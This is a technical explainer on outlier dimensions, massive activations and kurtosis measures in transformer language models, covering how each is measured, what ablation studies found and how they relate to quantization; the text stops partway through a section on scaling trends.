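# Heavy-tailed activations, outlier dimensions and massive activations in language models

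## Hidden states as a table of tokens and dimensions

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists layer by layer and uses the final ones to predict the next token. The lists for all the tokens at a given layer make up the model's hidden state. Most of the numbers in it are small, but a few are enormous, and researchers use the word "outliers" for several different kinds of large value. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a largest value of about 2,600 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, where the median magnitude was 0.2. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also reports large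 peaks in 24 released versions of more recent open models, ranging from about a hundred to about 700,000.

These values make it harder to run a model in low-precision arithmetic. They also distort the statistics that researchers use to study what a model represents.

### Columns, rows and entries

A hidden state can be pictured as a table X, with one row for each of T tokens and one column for each of d dimensions. Each number in the table, $X_{t,j}$, is an activation. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the table for a ten-token sentence holds about 40,000 activations. The model produces a new table after every layer. The rows change with the text, but a given column, such as dimension 1,415, keeps the same position in every layer and for every input.

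An outlier can be a large column, a large row or a single large entry. An invented table with four tokens and five dimensions contains all of these at once:

| | dim. 1 | dim. 2 | dim. 3 | dim. 4 | dim. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 21 | 0.3 | 2,000 |
| token 2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| token 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| token 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

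Dimension 3 is a large column because every token has a value near 20 there. The 2,000 is a large entry, specific to one token and one dimension. Token 1 is a large row because its vector has a length of about 2,000, while the other tokens' vectors have lengths of about 20.

A large entry always makes its row long, but whether it also makes its column large depends on how we measure columns. In the four-row table, dimension 5 has both the highest maximum and the highest average magnitude, about 500. If we added 4,092 ordinary tokens, its average would drop to about 0.7, while dimension 3's would stay near 20. So two researchers who measure columns differently can disagree about which columns are outliers in the same model. Something like this happens in practice. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the outlier columns that obstruct one common form of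 8-bit arithmetic to a few tokens with very long rows.

A row can also be long without containing any single huge entry. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined values inside an early layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the largest exceeded 1,500. The paper applied a rotation, which mixes the coordinates but leaves the length of every row unchanged. The largest value fell to about 15, but the affected tokens' rows remained hundreds of times larger than those of ordinary tokens.

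Real models often mix these patterns. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that certain columns in GPT2-Medium, a 2019 model from OpenAI, were large at every token position, with the most extreme values at the first token. Such a column is usually called an outlier dimension, and a single extreme entry is usually called a massive activation. Sun and colleagues describe a massive activation as a scalar, identified by a token and a dimension together, and an outlier dimension as a vector with one activation for each token.

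The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a column of the table, as does much of the engineering literature. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and it usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a unit vector in the d-dimensional space. A direction need not lie along any column. One spread equally across all 4,096 dimensions has a component of only 1/64 in each, so a feature present with strength 10 changes each entry of its row by about 0.16. That is less than the median magnitude in LLaMA2-7B, so someone scanning the table for large numbers would not notice it.

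Researchers described unusual columns, or dimensions, before they reported extreme values confined to a few tokens. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, described persistent "outlier neurons" in the text encoders BERT and RoBERTa. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) described "outlier dimensions" in *BERT Busters*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) described "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*, and Dettmers and colleagues (2022) described "outlier features". Early in 2024, *IntactKV* (2024) and Sun and colleagues reported, at about the same time, much larger values confined to a few tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) linked these values to patterns in attention. Work in 2026 has mostly examined how the values arise. It includes *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by Sun, Canziani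 and colleagues (2026), *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026).

### How a transformer fills the table

The first version of the table comes from a lookup: the model stores a learned vector, the embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. A long series of blocks then modifies the table. Attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks, and one of each makes a layer. No block overwrites the table. Each one computes an update and adds it to what is already there. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, with $X_i$ for the table that enters block i and $F_i$ for the block's computation,

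$$X_{i+1} = X_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X_i)).$$

The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. If a block creates an outlier by adding 2,000 to an entry, the 2,000 therefore remains in every later table until another block adds something close to −2,000. Addition also doesn't limit how large an entry can get.

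What a block receives, though, is a rescaled copy of each row. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the rescaling step that most current models use, RMSNorm. For a row x with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}.$$

The $g_j$ are learned gains, one per dimension, which one can fold into the matrix that follows. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the row's mean before dividing; RMSNorm skips that step to save time. Without the gains, every normalized row has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for LLaMA2-7B. Multiplying a row by 10 or 1,000 therefore doesn't change what the next block receives.

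An outlier makes RMSNorm shrink the other entries in its row. Suppose a row has 4,096 entries, all with magnitude 0.2. Their root mean square is 0.2, so RMSNorm scales each to magnitude 1. If one entry is replaced with 2,600, the root mean square rises to about 40.6. After normalization, the large entry is 64 and each of the others has magnitude of about 0.005, some 200 times smaller than the 1 it would have had without the outlier. The outlier accounts for nearly all of the normalized row's fixed length, so the block receives almost no other information about that token. The residual stream still holds the original 2,600, because normalization acts only on the copy passed to the block.

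Attention is the part of the model that moves information between rows. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. From each normalized row a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token t, it compares that token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every token s up to and including t, and converts the results into weights:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_h})},$$

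where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This conversion is the softmax function. The head's output for token t is the average of the value vectors under these weights, $\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s$, and a further matrix maps it back to d dimensions. The exponential makes the weights sensitive to modest differences: a score that is higher by 5 earns about 150 times the weight.

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one. As Kaul and colleagues point out, this holds even when none of the available tokens is relevant to what the head does, so the head must still assign them a total weight of one. The sums stop at t because a model that predicts the next token must not use later ones, so the first token is the only one available from every position.

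A feed-forward block, by contrast, processes each row separately. In LLaMA2-7B and most models of similar design, it multiplies the normalized row by two different matrices, producing two vectors several times wider than the row. It applies a smooth nonlinear function to one vector, multiplies the result by the other vector entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to bring the product back to d dimensions. Engineers call this a gated block because one vector controls how much of the other gets through. Since both factors depend on the same row, an output entry can grow roughly with the square of how well the row matches some direction.

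### Averages over the table

Statistical summaries of hidden states mostly average over tokens, that is, down the columns. Write $x_t$ for row t as a column vector. The mean μ is the average of the $x_t$, and it has one component per dimension. The variance of a dimension is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. To capture how dimensions vary together one needs a d × d matrix, and there are two closely related candidates:

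$$M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t x_t^{\top}, \qquad C = M - \mu\mu^{\top}.$$

M is the second-moment matrix. Its entry in row j and column k is the average product of dimensions j and k, so its diagonal holds the mean square of each dimension. C is the covariance matrix, computed the same way after subtracting the mean row from every row, and its diagonal holds the variance of each dimension.

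The d principal components are the eigenvectors of C. The first is the direction along which the rows vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance along it, so the eigenvalues show what share of the total variance the first few components cover.

For a large column, the choice between M and C can matter a lot. Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, trained a one-billion-parameter model and found that the values in an ordinary column had a roughly Gaussian spread around zero. The outlier columns had means far from zero, which suggested to them that the whole distribution had shifted more than it had stretched. In an extreme case, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one dimension in the final layer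 of the language model XLNet had a mean of 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08. That mean alone adds 180², or 32,400, to the diagonal of M, and centering removes all of it. But the rogue dimensions they studied also tended to have unusually high variance, which centering does not remove.

Centering a column barely reduces the effect of a single large entry. Suppose a column holds 2,600 for one token out of 4,096 and values of about 0.2 for the rest. The large entry adds 2,600²/4,096, or about 1,650, to the mean square. The column's mean is below 1, so the variance is also about 1,650. Without the outlier, the mean square would be about 0.04, so one token raises it about 40,000-fold. The first principal component will therefore point almost directly along that dimension. Consistent with this, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components cover 50 to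 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where values reach about 8,000. Models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds of components.

The mean and covariance completely describe a Gaussian, or normal, distribution. Any other information about a set of hidden states is "non-Gaussian". For example, suppose the values in one column follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, while another column is zero except on one token in 10,000, where it is 100 or −100 with equal probability. Both columns have mean 0 and variance 1, so no summary based only on means and variances can distinguish them, but their kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers, is very different.

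Interpretability researchers have reason to expect rare, concentrated signals of this kind along any direction, not only along columns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles, which the paper calls superposition. This works when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together and so rarely interfere with each other.

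## Kurtosis and the three ways it is computed on activations

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}.$$

Because of the division, kurtosis has no units. Doubling every value or adding a constant to every value leaves it unchanged. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, a uniform distribution 1.8 and an exponential distribution 9. The minimum is 1, when all values are equally far from the mean. The column from the earlier example, ±100 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, has a variance of 1 and an average fourth power of 100⁴/10,000 = 10,000, so its kurtosis is 10,000.

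Kurtosis is the average of z⁴, where z is a value's deviation from the mean in standard deviations. This equals the average of z² with each value weighted by its share of the variance, which is why rare, extreme values matter so much. If a value 20 standard deviations from the mean supplies a tenth of the variance, it adds 0.1 × 400, or 40, to the kurtosis. Values near the mean contribute little. In a Gaussian, the 68 percent of values within one standard deviation of the mean supply less than 4 percent of the kurtosis.

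Papers compute kurtosis on activations in different ways. *KurTail* (2025), a quantization method, mentions the common practice of subtracting 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero. Statisticians call the result excess kurtosis. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a kurtosis of 3.66 for GPT-2 neurons on a set of film reviews. This is close to Gaussian if it is on the plain scale, where a Gaussian scores 3, but if it is excess kurtosis, the plain value is 6.66. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) computes kurtosis without subtracting the mean. All values below are on the plain scale.

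The choice of which numbers to average over causes more confusion. Researchers have computed "kurtosis" along the rows of a hidden state, along its columns, and on a summary of its columns. The results have different baselines and measure different things.

### Across the dimensions of one token

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, treated the d entries of each token's vector as d samples from a distribution, computed their kurtosis, and averaged the result over many tokens. This can be called "row kurtosis". They had first counted the dimensions in which any value exceeded 6, which picked out 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, but they wanted a measure that didn't depend on a threshold.

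The purpose was to test whether the model has a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinates have statistical properties that random directions lack. If it has none, each feature should lie along a random direction, which you can generate by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the list to length one. A token's vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so the entries of the vector should look like a Gaussian sample, with a kurtosis of 3.

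A kurtosis clearly above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. If every feature lay exactly along one coordinate and the features' strengths were Gaussian, the row would still look Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues considered this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. In their model the kurtosis was far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

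### After averaging over tokens

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reversed the order: they averaged over tokens first and compared dimensions afterwards. For each dimension they took the root mean square over all T tokens,

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_{t,j}^2},$$

and then divided the average of $s_j^4$ by the squared average of $s_j^2$. This "RMS kurtosis" is 1 when all dimensions have the same root mean square, and d when a single dimension accounts for everything.

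The expression under the square root is a diagonal entry of the second-moment matrix M, so $s_j^2 = M_{jj}$ and $s_j^4 = M_{jj}^2$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2} = \frac{d\,\sum_j M_{jj}^2}{\left(\sum_j M_{jj}\right)^2}.$$

The right-hand side equals one plus the ratio of the diagonal entries' variance to their squared mean, so RMS kurtosis measures how unevenly the mean squares are spread over the dimensions. The fourth powers in the formula are squares of averaged squares, so the result can be computed from M alone.

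This also explains the different baselines. With one token, there is nothing to average, so RMS kurtosis is row kurtosis without the centering, and Gaussian entries give 3. With T tokens, chance differences between dimensions average out, and the baseline drops to about 1 + 2/T.

The eigenvalues of M are not enough to calculate RMS kurtosis, because they carry no information about how the directions of large variation lie relative to the coordinates. Consider

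$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have eigenvalues 9 and 1, and M′ describes the same cloud of points turned by 45 degrees. The RMS kurtosis is 2 × (81 + 1)/10² = 1.64 for M and 2 × (25 + 25)/10² = 1 for M′. The eigenvalues set only an upper limit on the RMS kurtosis, here 1.64, which it reaches when the eigenvectors line up with the coordinate axes.

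He and colleagues connected this quantity to the similarity between tokens through a second identity. Writing $x_t$ for the vector of token t,

$$\sum_{j,k} M_{jk}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s,t} (x_s \cdot x_t)^2.$$

The diagonal entries that determine RMS kurtosis are part of the sum on the left. For RMS kurtosis to come near d, the sum on the right must be large relative to the total variation. This requires either that most tokens' vectors point along nearly the same line or that a few vectors are far longer than the rest. Either condition can also hold without high RMS kurtosis, because off-diagonal entries can account for much of the sum on the left. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained, the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 was also the one where the average correlation between tokens passed 0.8.

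They did not subtract each dimension's mean, and found that subtracting it made no qualitative difference in their models. It could make a large difference in a model with a dimension like the one in XLNet whose mean is 180.

### Along one direction, across tokens

The third quantity, "directional kurtosis", is computed along a direction $u$. Each token's vector $x_t$ has a component $u \cdot x_t$ along $u$, and the kurtosis of these $T$ numbers describes how that component varies over text. If $u$ lies along a coordinate axis, the directional kurtosis is the kurtosis of that coordinate's column.

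M determines the variance of $u \cdot x_t$ about zero, but not its fourth moment, which depends on averages of products of four entries of $x_t$. M contains only averages of products of two. Directional kurtosis is therefore the only one of the three that gives fourth-order information about how a direction behaves over data. Row kurtosis also uses fourth powers, but it compares coordinates within a token and doesn't measure variation between tokens.

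A neuron in a feed-forward block first computes $w \cdot x + b$, where x is the normalized hidden state, w a learned weight vector and b a constant. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed the kurtosis of this number over 100 million tokens for every neuron in several small models. Because kurtosis ignores shifts and scale, the result is the directional kurtosis of the normalized state along w. They also looked for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs as some neuron in each of four other models trained from different random starting points, and found 1,253 among the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium.

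The universal neurons typically had very high kurtosis, with values that were usually negative and occasionally very positive. The others had a kurtosis of about 3 and almost no skew, like a Gaussian. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the first pattern is what one would expect from a neuron that responds only to a specific feature. The second is compatible with a neuron that mixes many features, though a Gaussian shape alone doesn't establish that.

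The three measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. The example starts with a table of standard Gaussian values for 4,096 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. One version adds 20 to dimension 7 for every token, which makes a large column. The other sets dimension 7 to 1,280 for a single token, which makes a large entry. Either change raises the mean square of dimension 7 to about 401.

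| | Row kurtosis, averaged over tokens | RMS kurtosis | Directional kurtosis along dimension 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token near 20 | 35 | 33 | 3 |
| One token at 1,280 | 4 | 33 | 4,074 |

RMS kurtosis is the same in both versions because the diagonal of M is the same. Row kurtosis is higher for the shifted column, which affects every token, than for the single large entry, whose effect nearly disappears when averaged over tokens. The order reverses for kurtosis along dimension 7, because adding 20 to every value shifts a Gaussian without changing its kurtosis, while one value of 1,280 accounts for almost all of the column's variance.

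Some published figures fit none of these categories. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, report an average kurtosis of 3,076 for attention outputs in BERT-base. The kurtosis of N numbers cannot exceed N, and a row in BERT-base has 768 entries, so the calculation must have pooled several tokens. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, computed kurtosis over both whole tables and blocks of 16 by 16 entries. Over whole tables, a model with linear attention had milder tails than one with standard softmax attention, but it still had sharp peaks in individual blocks. Kurtosis within blocks matters for 4-bit formats in which small groups of values share a scale. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) takes the kurtosis of a neuron's effects on all the words in the vocabulary, rather than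 of activations, to find neurons that act strongly on only a few words.

### Why row kurtosis saturates

Row kurtosis is the version most often quoted as evidence of extreme outliers, but it is a poor guide to their size. Suppose a row has one entry of size A and d − 1 standard Gaussian entries. Centering changes the result by about 2 at most when d is 4,096, so it can be left out. The squares add up to about A² + d − 1 and the fourth powers to about A⁴ + 3(d − 1), which gives

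$$\mathrm{Kurt} \approx \frac{d\,\left(A^4 + 3(d-1)\right)}{\left(A^2 + d - 1\right)^2} \approx d\,s^2 + 3(1-s)^2, \qquad s = \frac{A^2}{A^2 + d - 1}.$$

Here s is the large entry's share of the row's squared length. The size A matters only through this share, which cannot exceed one. For d = 4,096:

| Size A of the large entry | Share s | Row kurtosis | Largest value ÷ median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
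| 5 | 0.6% | 3.1 | 7 |
| 20 | 9% | 35 | 30 |
| 64 | 50% | 1,025 | 95 |
| 200 | 91% | 3,371 | 297 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 4,088 | 2,965 |
| 20,000 | 99.999% | 4,096 | 29,652 |

Increasing the outlier from 20 to 200 multiplies the kurtosis by nearly a hundred, but increasing it from 2,000 to 20,000 adds only 0.2 percent. A second outlier can reduce the kurtosis, which levels off near d/2, or 2,048, when two entries of equal size dominate the row, however large they are. Near its ceiling, row kurtosis mostly indicates how few entries account for most of the row's norm.

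Kaul and colleagues set the outlier in the same model equal to the row width, d, and obtained a kurtosis of d − 4 + 12/d − 6/d². They concluded that kurtosis should grow in proportion to width. The GPT-2-style models they trained in the ordinary way fit this prediction. From width 1,024 to 2,048, the average kurtosis at the first token doubled, from 820 to 1,657, while the average maximum rose by only 41 percent, from about 40,200 to 56,800. From width 768 to 1,024, the maximum grew almost sixfold, but the kurtosis grew by only 59 percent. It is therefore better to divide row kurtosis by d before comparing models of different widths. This gives 0.80 and 0.81 for the two widest models.

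### Ratios, maxima and thresholds

The last column of the table is the max-to-median ratio, which has no upper limit. It divides the largest magnitude in a token's row by the row's median magnitude, and He and colleagues usually average it over tokens. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) computes the same ratio for each layer at successive training steps to track how massive activations develop. Even a purely Gaussian row of 4,096 entries has a ratio between 5 and 6. Rescaling the row doesn't change the ratio, so neither does RMSNorm without its gains. The ratio is the right measure of how far the largest value stands above the ordinary ones, but it depends only on the largest and median magnitudes, so a row with one outlier can have the same ratio as a row with fifty.

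The absolute maximum is useful for the narrower question of whether a value fits within the range of a number format, but it can mislead as a sign of outliers. One of the models that Kaul and colleagues trained with a modified optimizer and softmax had an average maximum of 388 at the first token, but its kurtosis was only 3.1 because all the entries in the row were large and none was unusual.

Maximum and kurtosis can also move in opposite directions. When Bondarenko and colleagues trained a small OPT, a GPT-style language model, with a softmax that can output exact zeros, the maximum fell from 340 to 63 while the kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728. Kurtosis is relative, so it can rise if the ordinary values shrink more than the extreme ones, or if the extreme ones become rarer. The perplexity of the 8-bit version, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 21 to 37. Bondarenko and colleagues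 had no explanation. In their other main comparisons both measures fell, except in one variant of BERT-base, where the kurtosis fell but the maximum barely changed.

Fixed thresholds are used instead to decide which dimensions or entries count as outliers. Dettmers and colleagues selected persistent columns by requiring a magnitude of at least 6, in the same dimension, in at least 25 percent of layers and 6 percent of token positions. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) states the usual criterion for massive activations, which comes from Sun and colleagues and selects extreme entries. It requires a maximum above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. In the Gaussian row above, an entry meets Sun and colleagues' criterion only once it reaches about 675, and by then the row kurtosis is already at 98 percent of its ceiling, so kurtosis can't rank massive activations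 by size.

A raw threshold of 6 may be extreme in one model and ordinary in another, because models differ in scale. Bondarenko and colleagues instead counted values more than six standard deviations from the mean of the whole table. This adapts to scale, but large outliers inflate the standard deviation and can keep smaller ones from being counted. In a row with an entry of 2,000 among standard Gaussian values, the standard deviation is about 31, so a second entry of 150 would not qualify.

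### Unstable estimates and weak predictions

Fourth moments are hard to estimate because a few values dominate them. Suppose a researcher randomly samples half of the tokens in the invented table with one entry of 1,280. The sample is equally likely to include or miss the token with that entry. The kurtosis along dimension 7 is near 2,040 if the sample includes it and near 3 if not, both far from the full table's 4,074. If a distribution has an infinite fourth moment, a sample still gives a finite kurtosis, but the estimate does not converge as the sample grows.

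Published results also vary a lot between training runs. For one variant of BERT-base, Bondarenko and colleagues report a kurtosis of 1,707 ± 1,249 over two runs, while the maximum varied much less, at 741 ± 66. Some of the variation in kurtosis may reflect real differences between the two models. Even within a single run, Dong and colleagues saw activation kurtosis jump repeatedly early in training, which they attribute to outlier columns that appear and disappear.

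Many engineers measure kurtosis hoping to predict how much quantization will degrade a model. He et al. found a strong association between the two across 15 combinations of architecture and training settings for a 125-million-parameter model. When kurtosis was 12 or less in their own architecture, 8-bit arithmetic raised perplexity by less than 0.75. However, models with similar kurtosis can degrade by very different amounts. Perplexity rose by 47 points in a standard model with a kurtosis of 25.6, but increases were under 4 points in a model with gated attention and a kurtosis of 28.8. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), which compared two optimizers, likewise concludes that activation kurtosis contributes to robustness but does not fully predict it.

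In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers to the same validation loss and then quantized weights and activations to 4 bits. Among the 760-million-parameter models, neither row kurtosis nor the max-to-median ratio at the last block correlated much with accuracy after quantization. Training with Shampoo produced the highest ratios, yet accuracy after quantization averaged 59 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 50 percent for Muon, which produced low ratios.

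Vlassis and colleagues attributed the mismatch to how errors propagate through the layers. They split the error at each layer into rounding error from the layer itself, error inherited from earlier layers, and an interaction between the two. The inherited error dominated almost everywhere. An outlier measure taken at one layer relates mainly to that layer's own rounding error, not to how much later layers amplify it. The models trained with Muon had the highest amplification in their linear layers, which may explain why they lost so much accuracy despite their modest outliers.

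## Outlier dimensions: coordinates that are large for most tokens

An outlier dimension is a column whose values are unusually large for most tokens. This definition is loose, and nearly every group that has studied these columns has used its own test to find them. The tests don't always pick the same columns, which explains some of the disagreement about what outlier dimensions do.

### How researchers identify them

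Kovaleva and colleagues looked at the model's parameters, not its activations. In BERT, LayerNorm is the last step of each layer, so its parameters directly shape the hidden state. For dimension j it computes

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the row's entries, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are a learned gain and bias. A dimension is an outlier if its gain and its bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the average over dimensions, in at least half of the layers. The paper relaxed the rule to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa.

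An outlier dimension's LayerNorm gain can be unusually small as well as unusually large. In layer 9 of BERT-base, the average gain is 0.83. Dimension 308 has a gain of 1.62, while dimension 381 has a gain of 0.26, the smallest in the layer. Dimension 381 also has the largest bias, 0.70, so LayerNorm shrinks the variation in that dimension and adds a constant.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) added the condition that removing an outlier dimension must reduce accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by at least five times the usual amount. They added it because some dimensions with extreme parameters turned out not to matter much.

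Dettmers and colleagues used activations instead, counting a dimension as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of token positions. They chose 6 because 8-bit arithmetic stopped degrading the model once they separately handled all dimensions with values that large. They set the two percentages so that exactly one dimension would qualify in their smallest model. They applied the rule to the inputs of the attention projections and of the first feed-forward matrix, which in GPT-style models are normalized copies of the residual stream.

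Two later definitions also use activations. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) count a dimension as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average across dimensions. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) require a dimension's median to fall in the top 1 percent of all absolute values in the layer.

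A hypothetical model with 768 dimensions shows how much these rules can differ. Ordinary values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, removing an ordinary dimension lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, and the patterns below hold in every layer.

| Dimension | Gain and bias | Values across tokens | Accuracy lost if removed | Tests that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both extreme | near 20, standard deviation 1 | 15 points | parameters; parameters plus damage; magnitude; median |
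| B | both extreme | near 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.1 points | parameters |
| C | ordinary | near 20, standard deviation 1 | 0.1 points | magnitude; median |
| D | ordinary | near 0, standard deviation 2.5 | 0.1 points | variance |

The variance test misses A and C because their values, though large, barely change from token to token. The magnitude test misses D, whose values exceed 6 on fewer than 2 percent of tokens.

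Real models show milder versions of this. In BERT-base, dimensions 92, 145, 225, 308 and 381 have an extreme gain, but only 308 and 381 also have an extreme bias. In RoBERTa, nine dimensions have an unusual bias, but Puccetti and colleagues count only two of them, 77 and 588, as outliers. In another BERT training run, they found that dimension 674 met the size criterion, but removing it alone did no clear damage.

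### What happens when they are removed

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a dimension by setting its gain and bias to zero in every layer. For each dimension, this changes two parameters in each of BERT-base's 12 layers, or 24 of its roughly 110 million parameters. They then measured the cross-entropy loss on masked words and compared it with the loss after disabling the same number of random dimensions.

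| Model | Dimensions removed | Parameters set to zero | Loss, intact | Loss, random dimensions removed | Loss, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |

Zeroing parameters did the most damage when they were in the same dimension throughout the model. Zeroing the 24 largest gains anywhere in BERT-base, along with their biases, raised the loss only to 2.74, so extreme size alone did not explain the damage.

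The same removal hurt BERT-base after fine-tuning, meaning further training on a specific task. Accuracy on MNLI fell by 28 points, and the score on STS-B, which measures sentence similarity, fell by 44. The two dimensions had different effects. Removing 308 alone lowered the STS-B score by 23 points but the score on CoLA, a grammar test, by only 2, while removing 381 lowered STS-B by 4 points and CoLA by 22. Puccetti and colleagues replicated the effect over five fine-tuning runs, with MNLI accuracy falling from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. They found a weaker effect in an image model, whose accuracy on a 100-class task fell from 92.5 to 84.9 percent, and no effect in a protein model or an audio model.

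GPT-style models gave similar results, with more variation. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one outlier dimension in GPT-2, its loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. Dettmers and colleagues found that zeroing at most seven outlier dimensions per model raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for seven random dimensions.

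Macocco and colleagues tested eight newer models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, removing outliers only from the last layer. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in Qwen-14B (38 dimensions removed), from 43.0 to 34.3 percent in Pythia-12B (36) and from 49.2 to 41.8 percent in Llama-8B (12). But it fell by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, although both had dimensions that met the definition. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing dimension 3848 alone from LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion, reduced the model's output to repetitive loops, whereas removing the largest dimension from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy by four points.

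These results show that many models depend on the outlier dimensions, but not that the dimensions carry information. The experiments replace values with zero. For a dimension whose values are usually near 20, zero is far outside the range seen in training, so the damage combines the effect of removing a constant with the effect of removing the variation between tokens. Replacing each value with the dimension's mean would separate the two. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that when they disabled dimensions 308 and 381 before fine-tuning instead of after it, no task lost more than 2.9 points. BERT can evidently learn these tasks without the two dimensions, even though it fails if it loses them after fine-tuning.

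### The 2022 picture of growth with scale

In 2022, outlier dimensions seemed to result from model size. Dettmers and colleagues counted them in ten models, and the table below shows six of those models. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
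| GPT-2 | 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq | 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

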